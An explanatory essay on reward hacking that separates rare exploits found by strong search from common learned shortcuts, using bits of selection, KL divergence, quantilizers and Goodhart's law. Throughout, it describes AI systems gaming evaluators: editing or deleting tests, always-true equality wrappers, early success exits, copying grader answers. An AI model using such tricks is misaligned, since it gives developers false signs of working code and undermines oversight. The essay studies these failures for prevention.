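# Exploits that need strong search and shortcuts that any learner would acquire: how to tell them apart

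## Extreme solutions and learned shortcuts

In reward hacking, a trained AI system earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. For example, a coding assistant may delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and a simulated boat may circle to collect bonus points and never finish its race. Two different processes lead to such failures. In one, a search compares so many options that it finds a rare, extreme one that scores high without accomplishing the task, which a weaker search would have missed. In the other, ordinary learning settles on a feature or rule that happened to correlate with success in training. The two processes call for different remedies, but an engineer often cannot tell from the failed output alone which one produced it.

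### Scores, tasks and learners

The intended task is what the designers wanted done. Developers can rarely score it directly, so they score a measurable proxy instead. In everyday examples from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (short programs that run code on a known input and check the result) is a proxy for working code.

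The evaluator is whatever computes the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual evaluators for language models. Some are reward models, networks that learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Others are language models acting as judges, or programs such as test suites and mathematics checkers. All of them lose information about the task. For example, Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a test suite checks only some of the many requirements in a software specification. An exploit is behavior that the evaluator scores highly even though it fails the intended task.

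Developers commonly train coding models by taking a public code repository, returning it to its state before a bug was fixed, and giving the model a description of the bug. They then run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing these tests only approximates a correct fix, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), and the known exploits include editing the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

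Developers can use a score to train a system or to select among its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. An exploit and a real solution with the same score get the same reinforcement. In best-of-n, the parameters stay fixed while the system produces n outputs, and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods apply search pressure, which grows with the number of options compared and with how strongly the method favors the best-scoring ones. The reference policy is the system before the optimization in question, where "policy" is the field's word for whatever determines a system's outputs. Its propensity for a given exploit is the rate at which it produces that exploit unprompted.

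Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others. Every learner has one, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two learned functions that both do well on the training data but differ on new data. Which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive biases and on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters. A learned rule is a shortcut if it relies on something that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about. Rogero cites a model that was trained to recognize pneumonia in chest scans but instead identified scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The model was trained by supervised learning on labeled images, without reinforcement learning.

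### Two ways to fail at sorting

In a hypothetical example, developers train a language model to write programs that sort lists of numbers. A test suite runs each program on several lists and checks whether the output equals the correct answer. The proxy is the share of tests passed.

Suppose first that every list used in training happened to be sorted except for a few separate pairs of swapped neighbors. A program that goes through such a list once, swapping any two neighbors that are in the wrong order, always sorts it. It turns 1, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but it turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 3, 2, 1, 4. Because the single-pass program is short and passed every test in training, the model learned to write it and now does so nearly every time. The test results were correct for the lists used, but those lists never included one that a single pass would fail to sort.

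Suppose instead that the training lists were varied and that the model usually writes honest sorting programs. The test suite also includes some very long lists with a tight time limit, and every honest program fails at least one of those tests. But one program in 200 returns an object that redefines equality so that any comparison with it comes out true. The suite checks each output by comparing it with the correct answer, so this program gets a perfect score.

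Developers who draw one program from this model will get the always-true program 0.5% of the time. If they draw n programs and keep the best, they will get it whenever it appears at least once, because no other program scores as high. The probability of this is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, so more selection, with no change to the model, raises the chance to about 5% for 10 draws, 39% for 100 and over 99% for 1,000.

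The always-true program has a real counterpart. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by violating it. One method models used was a wrapper class whose equality check always returned true.

Another real case involves sorting itself and is harder to classify. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving them and keeping those that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which is never out of order. How clever an exploit looks is a poor guide to how much search it took. This one looks ingenious, but a rather weak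 search might have been enough, because an edit that cuts a program short is probably easy to find by chance.

### Why the difference matters in practice

The origin of a failure affects what a test of a weak system can show. Ten programs and a few shuffled lists will expose the single-pass habit, since almost any program the model writes has it. Ten programs will miss the always-true exploit about 95% of the time, and the developers would need to check roughly 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If light testing finds no failures, that is therefore decent evidence against a common shortcut, provided that the tests vary the right thing, but weak evidence against an exploit that only a large search will find.

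*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that a training run can be free of exploitation even when the judge is flawed. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some of these judges accept degenerate answers, such as a lone opening brace, but the model can exploit this flaw only if it produces such answers. The base model almost never did, with 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matching any of the 14 known patterns. Control runs against the most vulnerable of the four main judges therefore showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. When the researchers planted the patterns in the model's earlier fine-tuning data, exploitation appeared in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems.

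*Context disaster*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, makes the general point that a system may choose well from a narrow range of options and badly from a wider one, even though its way of choosing has not changed. It compares early testing to drawing from one barrel to learn about another. The draws can be informative if the barrels are similar, but they carry no statistical guarantee. Similarly, tests of the programs that developers keep from batches of 10 carry no statistical guarantee about the programs they keep from batches of 1,000.

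The difference also determines whether more varied data will help. Training on shuffled lists would remove the reward for the single-pass program and give the model a reason to learn real sorting. Shah and colleagues fixed one of their own cases this way. A game-playing agent trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, but agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not. More lists would not fix the always-true program, which passes any test that relies on the same comparison. For that program, developers have to repair the evaluator, for instance by converting the output to plain numbers before comparing it. The researchers in the evolution anecdotes likewise got working programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviors.

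Limiting the optimization has the reverse effect, protecting against rare exploits but not frequent ones. Cutting the number of draws from 1,000 to 10 lowers the chance of keeping the always-true program from over 99% to about 5%, though it also gives up some of the gain from choosing among honest programs. The same cut doesn't help with the model that writes single-pass programs, because its first draw is already wrong. Any such limit is also subject to Wahi's caution that even a small change to a system can concentrate its outputs on an exploit that was already common.

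### Neighboring distinctions

Researchers more often divide these failures into specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, names these as two sources of misalignment. Specification gaming occurs when the specification is flawed, while goal misgeneralization occurs when the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results in new situations. The always-true program is a case of specification gaming, and the single-pass program is close to goal misgeneralization.

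The match is only partial, though. An engineer can know that a specification is flawed without knowing how much search it takes to find the flaw. If half of the model's programs redefined equality, the test suite would be as flawed as before, but two or three draws would usually reveal the flaw. People in the field also use the terms loosely. Rogero counts the pneumonia model as a reward hacker, and Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among terms that are synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. Sorting failures by how much search they need at least relies on a quantity that engineers can measure.

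Goodhart's law is the usual name for the wider problem. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: choosing the option with the highest proxy score also selects for the noise in the proxy, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests.
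- Extremal: selection reaches options so unusual that the relationship between proxy and goal, which held among ordinary options, no longer holds.
- Causal: the person using the proxy acts in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

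Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. Extremal Goodhart bears most directly on strong search. *Edge instantiation*, an essay on advanced AI, gives the starkest version of the worry, which is that for most goals anyone might try to formalize, the maximum would lie at some weird edge of the space of solutions. The four variants describe how a proxy and a goal diverge, but not how much search it takes for that to happen.

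### Two questions

In the sorting example, engineers can separate the two kinds of failure by how much search each one needs, because the propensities are known by construction. One model writes the faulty program nearly every time and the other writes it once in 200. In real systems, engineers don't have a list of possible exploits with their rates, and reinforcement learning changes the rates during training. By the time anyone checks, a model may routinely produce an exploit that originally took a long search to find.

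The same separation does not sort systems by whether they model intent, that is, whether they represent what the designers wanted as distinct from what the evaluator accepts. Best-of-n draws samples, scores them and keeps the best, with no representation of what anyone wants. Wahi makes the same point about optimizers in general, which can concentrate on an evaluator's mistakes merely by retaining whatever scores well. So redefining equality need not come from a system that understood the test suite and decided to cheat, even though it looks more deliberate than the single-pass program, which looks like an innocent mistake.

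The inference can fail in the other direction too. Zhong and colleagues stated the designers' wishes plainly in the prompt, telling models to put the specification ahead of the tests. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the tasks in one of their benchmarks, with up to ten submissions allowed per task. At that rate, an exploit needs hardly any outside selection to appear. The cheating rate alone cannot show whether the model represented the designers' wishes while it cheated.

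## How to measure the search an exploit needs

The search an exploit needs is the number of draws from the reference policy required to find it, or the logarithm of that number. Both follow from the exploit's propensity. The measure applies most directly to best-of-n, where the system stays fixed, but it can also be used to compare other kinds of optimization.

### Draws and bits

If a system produces an exploit with probability p on each independent draw, the exploit first appears after 1/p draws on average. For the always-true sorting program, p = 0.005, so the average is 200 draws. A few long waits pull this average up, so the exploit usually appears sooner. The chance that it has appeared passes 50% at 139 draws and reaches 63% at 200.

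Propensities vary over many orders of magnitude, so a logarithm is more convenient. An exploit with propensity p needs log₂(1/p) bits of selection, where each bit halves the options. The always-true program needs 7.6 bits, while the single-pass program needs almost none because its model writes it nearly every time. Each further bit doubles the number of draws, so ten bits correspond to about a thousand draws and twenty bits to about a million.

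The measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the share at least as good as the one achieved, and taking the base-two logarithm of one over that share. The share depends on a default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, also assumes a default distribution. For a trained system, the reference policy supplies this distribution and the proxy score supplies the ranking.

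Yudkowsky's share counts every outcome that ranks at least as high as the exploit, including honest ones. In the sorting example, only the exploit gets a perfect score, so the share equals its propensity. Suppose another 2% of the model's programs were honest and also passed every test. A perfect score would then need only 5.3 bits, but one in five perfect programs would be an exploit. If the developers broke ties at random, the exploit's share of the programs they keep would not rise above 20%, however many they drew. An exploit's rarity therefore has to be considered alongside the number of honest outputs that score as well.

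Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that his measure ignores the number of trials and the effort a search takes. One of them said that finding the highest of many peaks can be much harder than climbing a single hill, even if both take the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to describe how a space looks to a particular search method. The objection matters for any search that builds on partial success, but not for blind sampling, where bits convert directly into draws. Suppose an exploit consists of ten edits, each with a one-in-four chance of being right. Getting all ten right at once takes 20 bits, or about a million draws. If the score rises with every correct edit and the search keeps each improvement, it takes about four tries per edit, or 40 in all.

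### Distance from the reference policy

Reinforcement learning changes a system's probabilities, so counting draws doesn't describe how far it has gone. Researchers usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it for an optimized policy q and a reference policy p as

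D(q‖p) = average over outputs y drawn from q of log(q(y)/p(y)).

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the optimized policy often produces outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

A policy that always produces an exploit of propensity 0.005 must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.005) = 5.3 nats from the reference policy, which equals the 7.6 bits of selection found earlier. By contrast, raising the exploit from 0.5% to 50% of outputs can take as little as 2.8 bits, because the other half of the outputs can stay almost as they were.

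For best-of-n, researchers had commonly computed the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, for 1,000 draws. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their example, a system has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Even if best-of-n always returned the better output, the divergence from the reference policy would be only one bit, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

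In general, the true divergence stops growing once n is far above 1/p, where p is the probability of the top-scoring output. The formula is approximately correct when every output is so unlikely that draws rarely repeat. At 10,000 draws from the sorting model, nearly all the selected programs are always-true programs and the policy has moved only 7.6 bits, but the formula gives 11.8 bits. The formula therefore overestimates how far the policy has moved when an exploit already makes up most of the selected outputs.

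### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarizes in *New paper* (2015), limits selection to bound the harm an optimizer can do. It ranks actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% and so applies 3.3 bits of selection, while a 0.01-quantilizer applies 6.6.

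The guarantee holds because a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). The quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of actions by score and scales up their probabilities by 1/q. If some actions cause harm that the score leaves out, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, even if nobody knows in advance which actions those are. That factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

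In the sorting example, a 0.1-quantilizer would return the always-true program 5% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer 50% of the time. Best-of-n has a similar cap, since it returns any given output at most n times as often as the reference policy does.

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. If a system already produces an exploit half the time, one bit of selection can make the exploit certain. The caps on how much more likely each choice can become also multiply over separate choices, so five 0.1-quantilized choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to 100,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

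Carey adds that the guarantee holds if the proxy can underrate an action by only a limited amount, even if it can overrate one without limit. If its errors have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. Agents that simply maximized the score gamed it in all three, and the quantilizers did better than them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, and only with the strictest setting, q = 0.01.

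### Representable, reachable and found

Discussions of reward hacking often conflate what a system can represent, what a given search can reach within its budget, and what that search finds.

A language model can represent almost any exploit. Wahi notes that such a model normally gives some positive probability to every finite text it is allowed to write, so an exploit can be possible in principle but inaccessible in practice. Some theoretical results concern only whether an exploit is possible in principle. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if moving between any two of the policies under consideration would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

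In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room it cleans adds one point to the true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must follow one of the eight fixed plans for which rooms to clean, but hackable if the robot may also act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

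Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite set of policies, at least one unhackable pair of rewards meets neither condition. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, however hard those policies are to find, so a hackable proxy may still be safe under a weak search.

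Whether a search can reach an exploit depends on its budget and method. Best-of-n needs at least 139 draws for an even chance of finding the always-true program. Reinforcement learning usually needs more than one success, because a single rewarded example does little to change a model's behavior. In the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues, every pattern the model came to exploit had first accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded responses.

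The base model produces such a pattern about once in 9,200 responses, which corresponds to 13 bits. A training run sampled 76,800 responses. One run without planted patterns, against a judge known to be exploitable, contained five such responses, and exploitation never took hold. To find the exploit, a best-of-n search over the same responses would have needed only one that the judge accepted. Because acceptance by the judge matters as well as propensity, the researchers' forecasts multiply the two.

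Chance also affects whether a search finds an exploit within its reach. Half of all searches with 139 draws will miss the always-true program. Training runs vary too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hacked. Runs with identical settings had different onsets, and a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of outputs per problem also shifted the onset. A run without hacking is therefore limited evidence about the next run, even with the same model and the same flawed evaluator.

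### A model with five outputs

Wahi built a small numerical model to show how the effect of search depends on which outputs are scored wrongly. A system has five possible outputs, which can be scored by either of two proxies. Proxy A greatly overrates the two rarest outputs, d and e, while proxy B gives a high score to the most common output, a, which is worthless.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
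|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draw has an average true reward of 0.3085. Under proxy A, best-of-n returns e unless all n draws miss it, so e has probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. It returns d if every draw misses e but at least one hits d, which has probability 0.995ⁿ − 0.96ⁿ. The same reasoning gives 0.96ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ for c, 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ for b and 0.5ⁿ for a. Multiplying each probability by the output's true reward and adding up gives the average true reward:

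0.1 + 0.3 × 0.995ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.96ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ.

The calculation for proxy B is the same except that the ranking, from lowest to highest, is e, d, b, c, a.

| Draws | Score, proxy A | True reward, proxy A | Score, proxy B | True reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
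| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, true reward peaks at about 0.68 with eight draws and then falls toward 0.10, while the proxy score keeps rising. By 90 draws, the selected output is worse on average than a single random draw. The timing depends on how many bits of selection each output takes: 2.3 for c or anything that scores higher, 4.6 for d or e, and 7.6 for e. Eight draws amount to about three bits, which is enough to find c, the best output, most of the time but usually not enough to find d or e, which the proxy overrates.

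Under proxy B, the worthless output already ranks first, and finding it takes only one bit of search. True reward falls with the second draw and is close to zero by the eighth, so a cap of eight draws, which would be ideal under proxy A, would fail badly here.

Wahi also ran two other kinds of optimizer on the same outputs. The first could reweight the outputs freely according to their scores. Under proxy A it followed a similar course, with true reward rising to about 0.67 and then falling to 0.40 at the strongest setting tried. The second, a rough stand-in for changes to a prompt, could shift probability only in a fixed pattern and within a limited range. Under proxy A, where the error is rare, true reward ended at 0.60 because the optimizer could not concentrate entirely on e. The same restrictions did not protect it from the common error in proxy B, where true reward fell to 0.04.

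These curves are two of four possible shapes. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n, average true reward always follows one of these shapes as selection grows: it rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Related effects appear in real systems such as robot-control models, where *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that larger n increasingly favors candidates with over-optimistic scores.

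### Moving farther is not always worse

KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't reliably measure danger, even though stronger optimization can increase it. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of zero. The proxy wrongly gives the second output a score of 1, so the reference policy's average score is 1/3 instead of 0, even though its KL divergence is zero.

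Suppose one method can either leave the policy alone or change the three probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. A second method can leave it alone or change them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267. The first method's change is much larger, at 0.280 nats against 0.013, but it moves probability away from the overrated output, so the worst overestimate that method can produce is still the original one third. The second method can raise the overestimate to 0.4.

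KL divergence limits the damage a method can do, although it can't rank methods by that damage. Wahi shows that the average overestimate can change by at most M√(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats and M is the width of the range of scoring errors. In the counterexample, M is 1. The bound allows an increase of 0.37 for the large change, which actually lowers the overestimate, and 0.08 for the small change, which raises it by 0.07. A small divergence is therefore reassuring if scoring errors are modest, but a large one does not prove that anything has gone wrong.

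### Relative to a reference policy and a budget

The number of bits also depends on which system is used as the reference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models multi-step computer tasks that they could solve honestly or by cheating, for instance by copying answers from the grader's files. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and initial training data, but R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples.

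Cheating of any kind thus needs 7.4 bits of selection from V3 but only 2.8 from R1-Zero. An even chance of seeing it requires 116 draws from V3 and 5 from R1-Zero. The models' later training differs in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning caused the gap, much of the search happened during that training, before anyone sampled from R1-Zero.

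The figures for rare exploits are also rough. Thaman's 95% confidence interval for V3 runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, or from 10 bits down to 5.3. A count of zero gives only a minimum number of bits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but its true rate could be as high as 1.3%, so cheating needs at least about 6.3 bits. The requirement also depends on the tasks. On harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat, V3's rate rose to 3.9%, which lowers the requirement to 4.7 bits.

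"Reachable only through strong optimization" is therefore a matter of degree, and the phrase has a definite meaning only for a specified reference policy, set of tasks and budget.

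## Why strong search reaches solutions that weak search misses

The best honest solutions to a hard problem are rare, and developers run large searches to find them, so rarity alone doesn't make an output bad. Search does harm only if exploits outnumber good solutions among the highest-scoring outputs, even though higher scores tend to accompany better work among ordinary outputs. The mathematics shows fairly precisely when to expect this.

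### Noise and extremes

In the mildest case, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant use this as their simple model of regressional Goodhart, with normally distributed noise. Suppose the goal and the noise both average zero and have the same variance. On average, half of an option's score is then noise, so an option that scores 4 has an average goal value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an average goal value of 3. These scores overstate the goal value, but choosing the highest score is still the best strategy, and more search still helps.

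Extremal Goodhart is different because the relationship between proxy and goal itself changes at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. In "model insufficiency", someone fits a simplified proxy to ordinary cases, and selection then moves to cases where the simplification fails. Developers might notice that, between 50 and 300 words, longer answers are better, reward length, and end up with answers of 5,000 words. In a "change in regime", the proxy is correct in one region and wrong in another. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its highest readings no longer predict damage the way moderate ones do.

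A third possibility is that the correlation is real, but the limits on which options can exist determine where the highest score lies. Suppose that every option has a proxy score and a goal value, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that the squares of the two numbers can't add up to more than 16 for any option. The highest possible score is then 4, and the only option that reaches it has a goal value of 0.

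The average goal value is 1.6 for options that score 2. It peaks at about 2.1 for scores near 2.9, then falls to 1.7 at a score of 3.5 and 0.7 at 3.9. The best of 50 draws typically scores a little over 2, so a search of that size would show only that goal value improves as the score rises. Finding an option that scores above 3.5 takes about 200,000 draws on average. A small sample therefore reveals the correlation but gives almost no information about the boundary, which determines the result of a very large search.

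### Edge instantiation

*Edge instantiation* applies this idea to advanced AI. Its main example starts from researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile and train them on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. More faces fit when each one is smaller, so maximizing their number pushes their size to an extreme that nobody had in mind.

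Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because the variables compete for resources or otherwise limit one another. Sacrificing a variable that isn't in the objective doesn't lower the score, so a thorough search will do it for even a tiny gain. A weak search may leave that variable near its usual value because it never finds the trade.

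Satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough, may not solve this problem if the agent still maximizes expected utility. In the essay's example, an artificial sorcerer's apprentice has to fill a cauldron, and gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The apprentice gains nothing from adding more water than that, except where it raises the chance of success. If four buckets give a 99.9% chance of success, and building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron gives 99.99%, an apprentice that maximizes expected utility will build the helpers.

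Suppose instead that the apprentice accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop also meets this standard. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the apprentice carries out, so the choice depends on the process that proposes plans. Banning flooding specifically may not help, because the next-best plan may also be extreme.

These examples are thought experiments about systems far more capable than a program that samples code, and the essay presents the problem's resistance to simple fixes as a hypothesis. The underlying claim about optimization is less speculative and can be checked in small cases.

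### Goodhart's curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why a search can concentrate on a proxy's errors without being designed to. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even if every estimate is correct on average.

In the article's example, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad ones about 90% of the time, compared with 38% if there were only one action of each kind. Widening the search makes the choice worse because each additional bad action is another chance for a huge overestimate, while estimates of the good actions stay close to their true value.

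Similarly, a search over outputs favors regions where the evaluator is least reliable. Arbital adds that a more powerful search can find smaller flaws, but says nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. It cites Garrabrant's observation that when the quantities are normally distributed and positively correlated, picking the highest proxy score is still the best strategy. Later work has filled in many of the missing conditions.

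### Light and heavy tails

The proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the goal and X is the error, assumed for now to be independent of V. The effect of strong selection depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential as x grows, as in a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential, as in a power law where it is proportional to x⁻³.

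Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result for each case by asking what happens to the average goal value of options that score above t as t grows:

- Suppose that the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of an error above t, tends to zero. If the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit, its average then grows without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average goal value returns to what it was with no selection at all.

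The second outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart. The name is somewhat misleading because, when errors are independent, extreme selection removes the benefit of selecting but does not push the goal below its starting average.

This example shows how late the difference can appear. Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. In the first version, the error follows a power law and exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1. In the second version, the error is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.087. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.96 in both. The table gives the average goal value of the options that survive selection.

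| Options kept | Bits of selection | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 560 | 9.1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 11.4 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 19.7 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Down to the top 10%, the two proxies give nearly the same results. Beyond that, selecting by the proxy with normal error keeps yielding better options, while selecting by the one with power-law error loses nearly all the earlier gains. With the power-law error, a worthless option needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a perfect option needs an error of 9. An error of at least 9 is only about 1.4 times as likely as one of at least 10, so a very high score is hardly any evidence of quality. With the normal error, large errors become rare so fast that the perfect option is far more likely to reach a very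 high score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes the same kinds of goal and error, along with several others. With exponential error, the borderline case, the average goal value rises and then levels off. If goal and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier. A proxy stays excellent under extreme selection if its errors have a sufficiently lighter tail than the goal.

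They also offer a rough rule for power-law errors, which is to select no more strictly than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would permit selecting only about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious: in the case above, it would stop at the top 30%, although the average goal value keeps rising until about the top 8%. Still, it shows that a high correlation among ordinary options guarantees little about the results of stricter selection.

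Heavy tails also undermine a limit on KL divergence. The bound given earlier, M√(D/2), is useful only if the range of scoring errors, M, is limited. Suppose that the reference policy's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, for an average of 1.5. A new policy could behave the same way except that one output in 1,000 scores above 10,000. Its average score would be over 10, but its divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy combines an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n does not allow this extreme for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because its average score can grow only as a power of log n.

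Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models. They used the models to score tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the distributions of reward looked mostly light-tailed. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring texts. A policy that used the best text from this search 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for that much divergence. The tails of the reward are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error, and they warn that future reward models may differ.

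If goal value doesn't fall as search gets stronger, that is only weak evidence that the errors have light tails. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws. Goal value eventually fell when errors were clearly heavy-tailed, but not when they were normal. When errors were only very mildly heavy-tailed, it rose throughout, because the fall that theory predicts lay beyond 512 draws.

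### Errors that depend on the goal

The independence assumption is convenient but probably false, because the features that make an answer bad may also be what persuades a judge to accept it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption in two cases.

In the first case, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. When m is large, the average goal value of options scoring above m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67m with no covariance, 0.61m with a covariance of 0.4 and 0.86m with a covariance of −0.4. The average goal value keeps rising with m at all three covariances, as it does for any proxy that is jointly normal with the goal and positively correlated with it.

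In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and options with a low goal value tend to have larger errors. Overall, the errors follow a power law. For one choice of parameters, about one option in 10,000 scores above 100, and the average goal value of those options is about 0.0001. Selection drives the goal toward its minimum instead of back to its starting average, as in the independent case. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster as the threshold rises if the error's tail is lighter. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that the goal need not return to its average when the errors depend on it.

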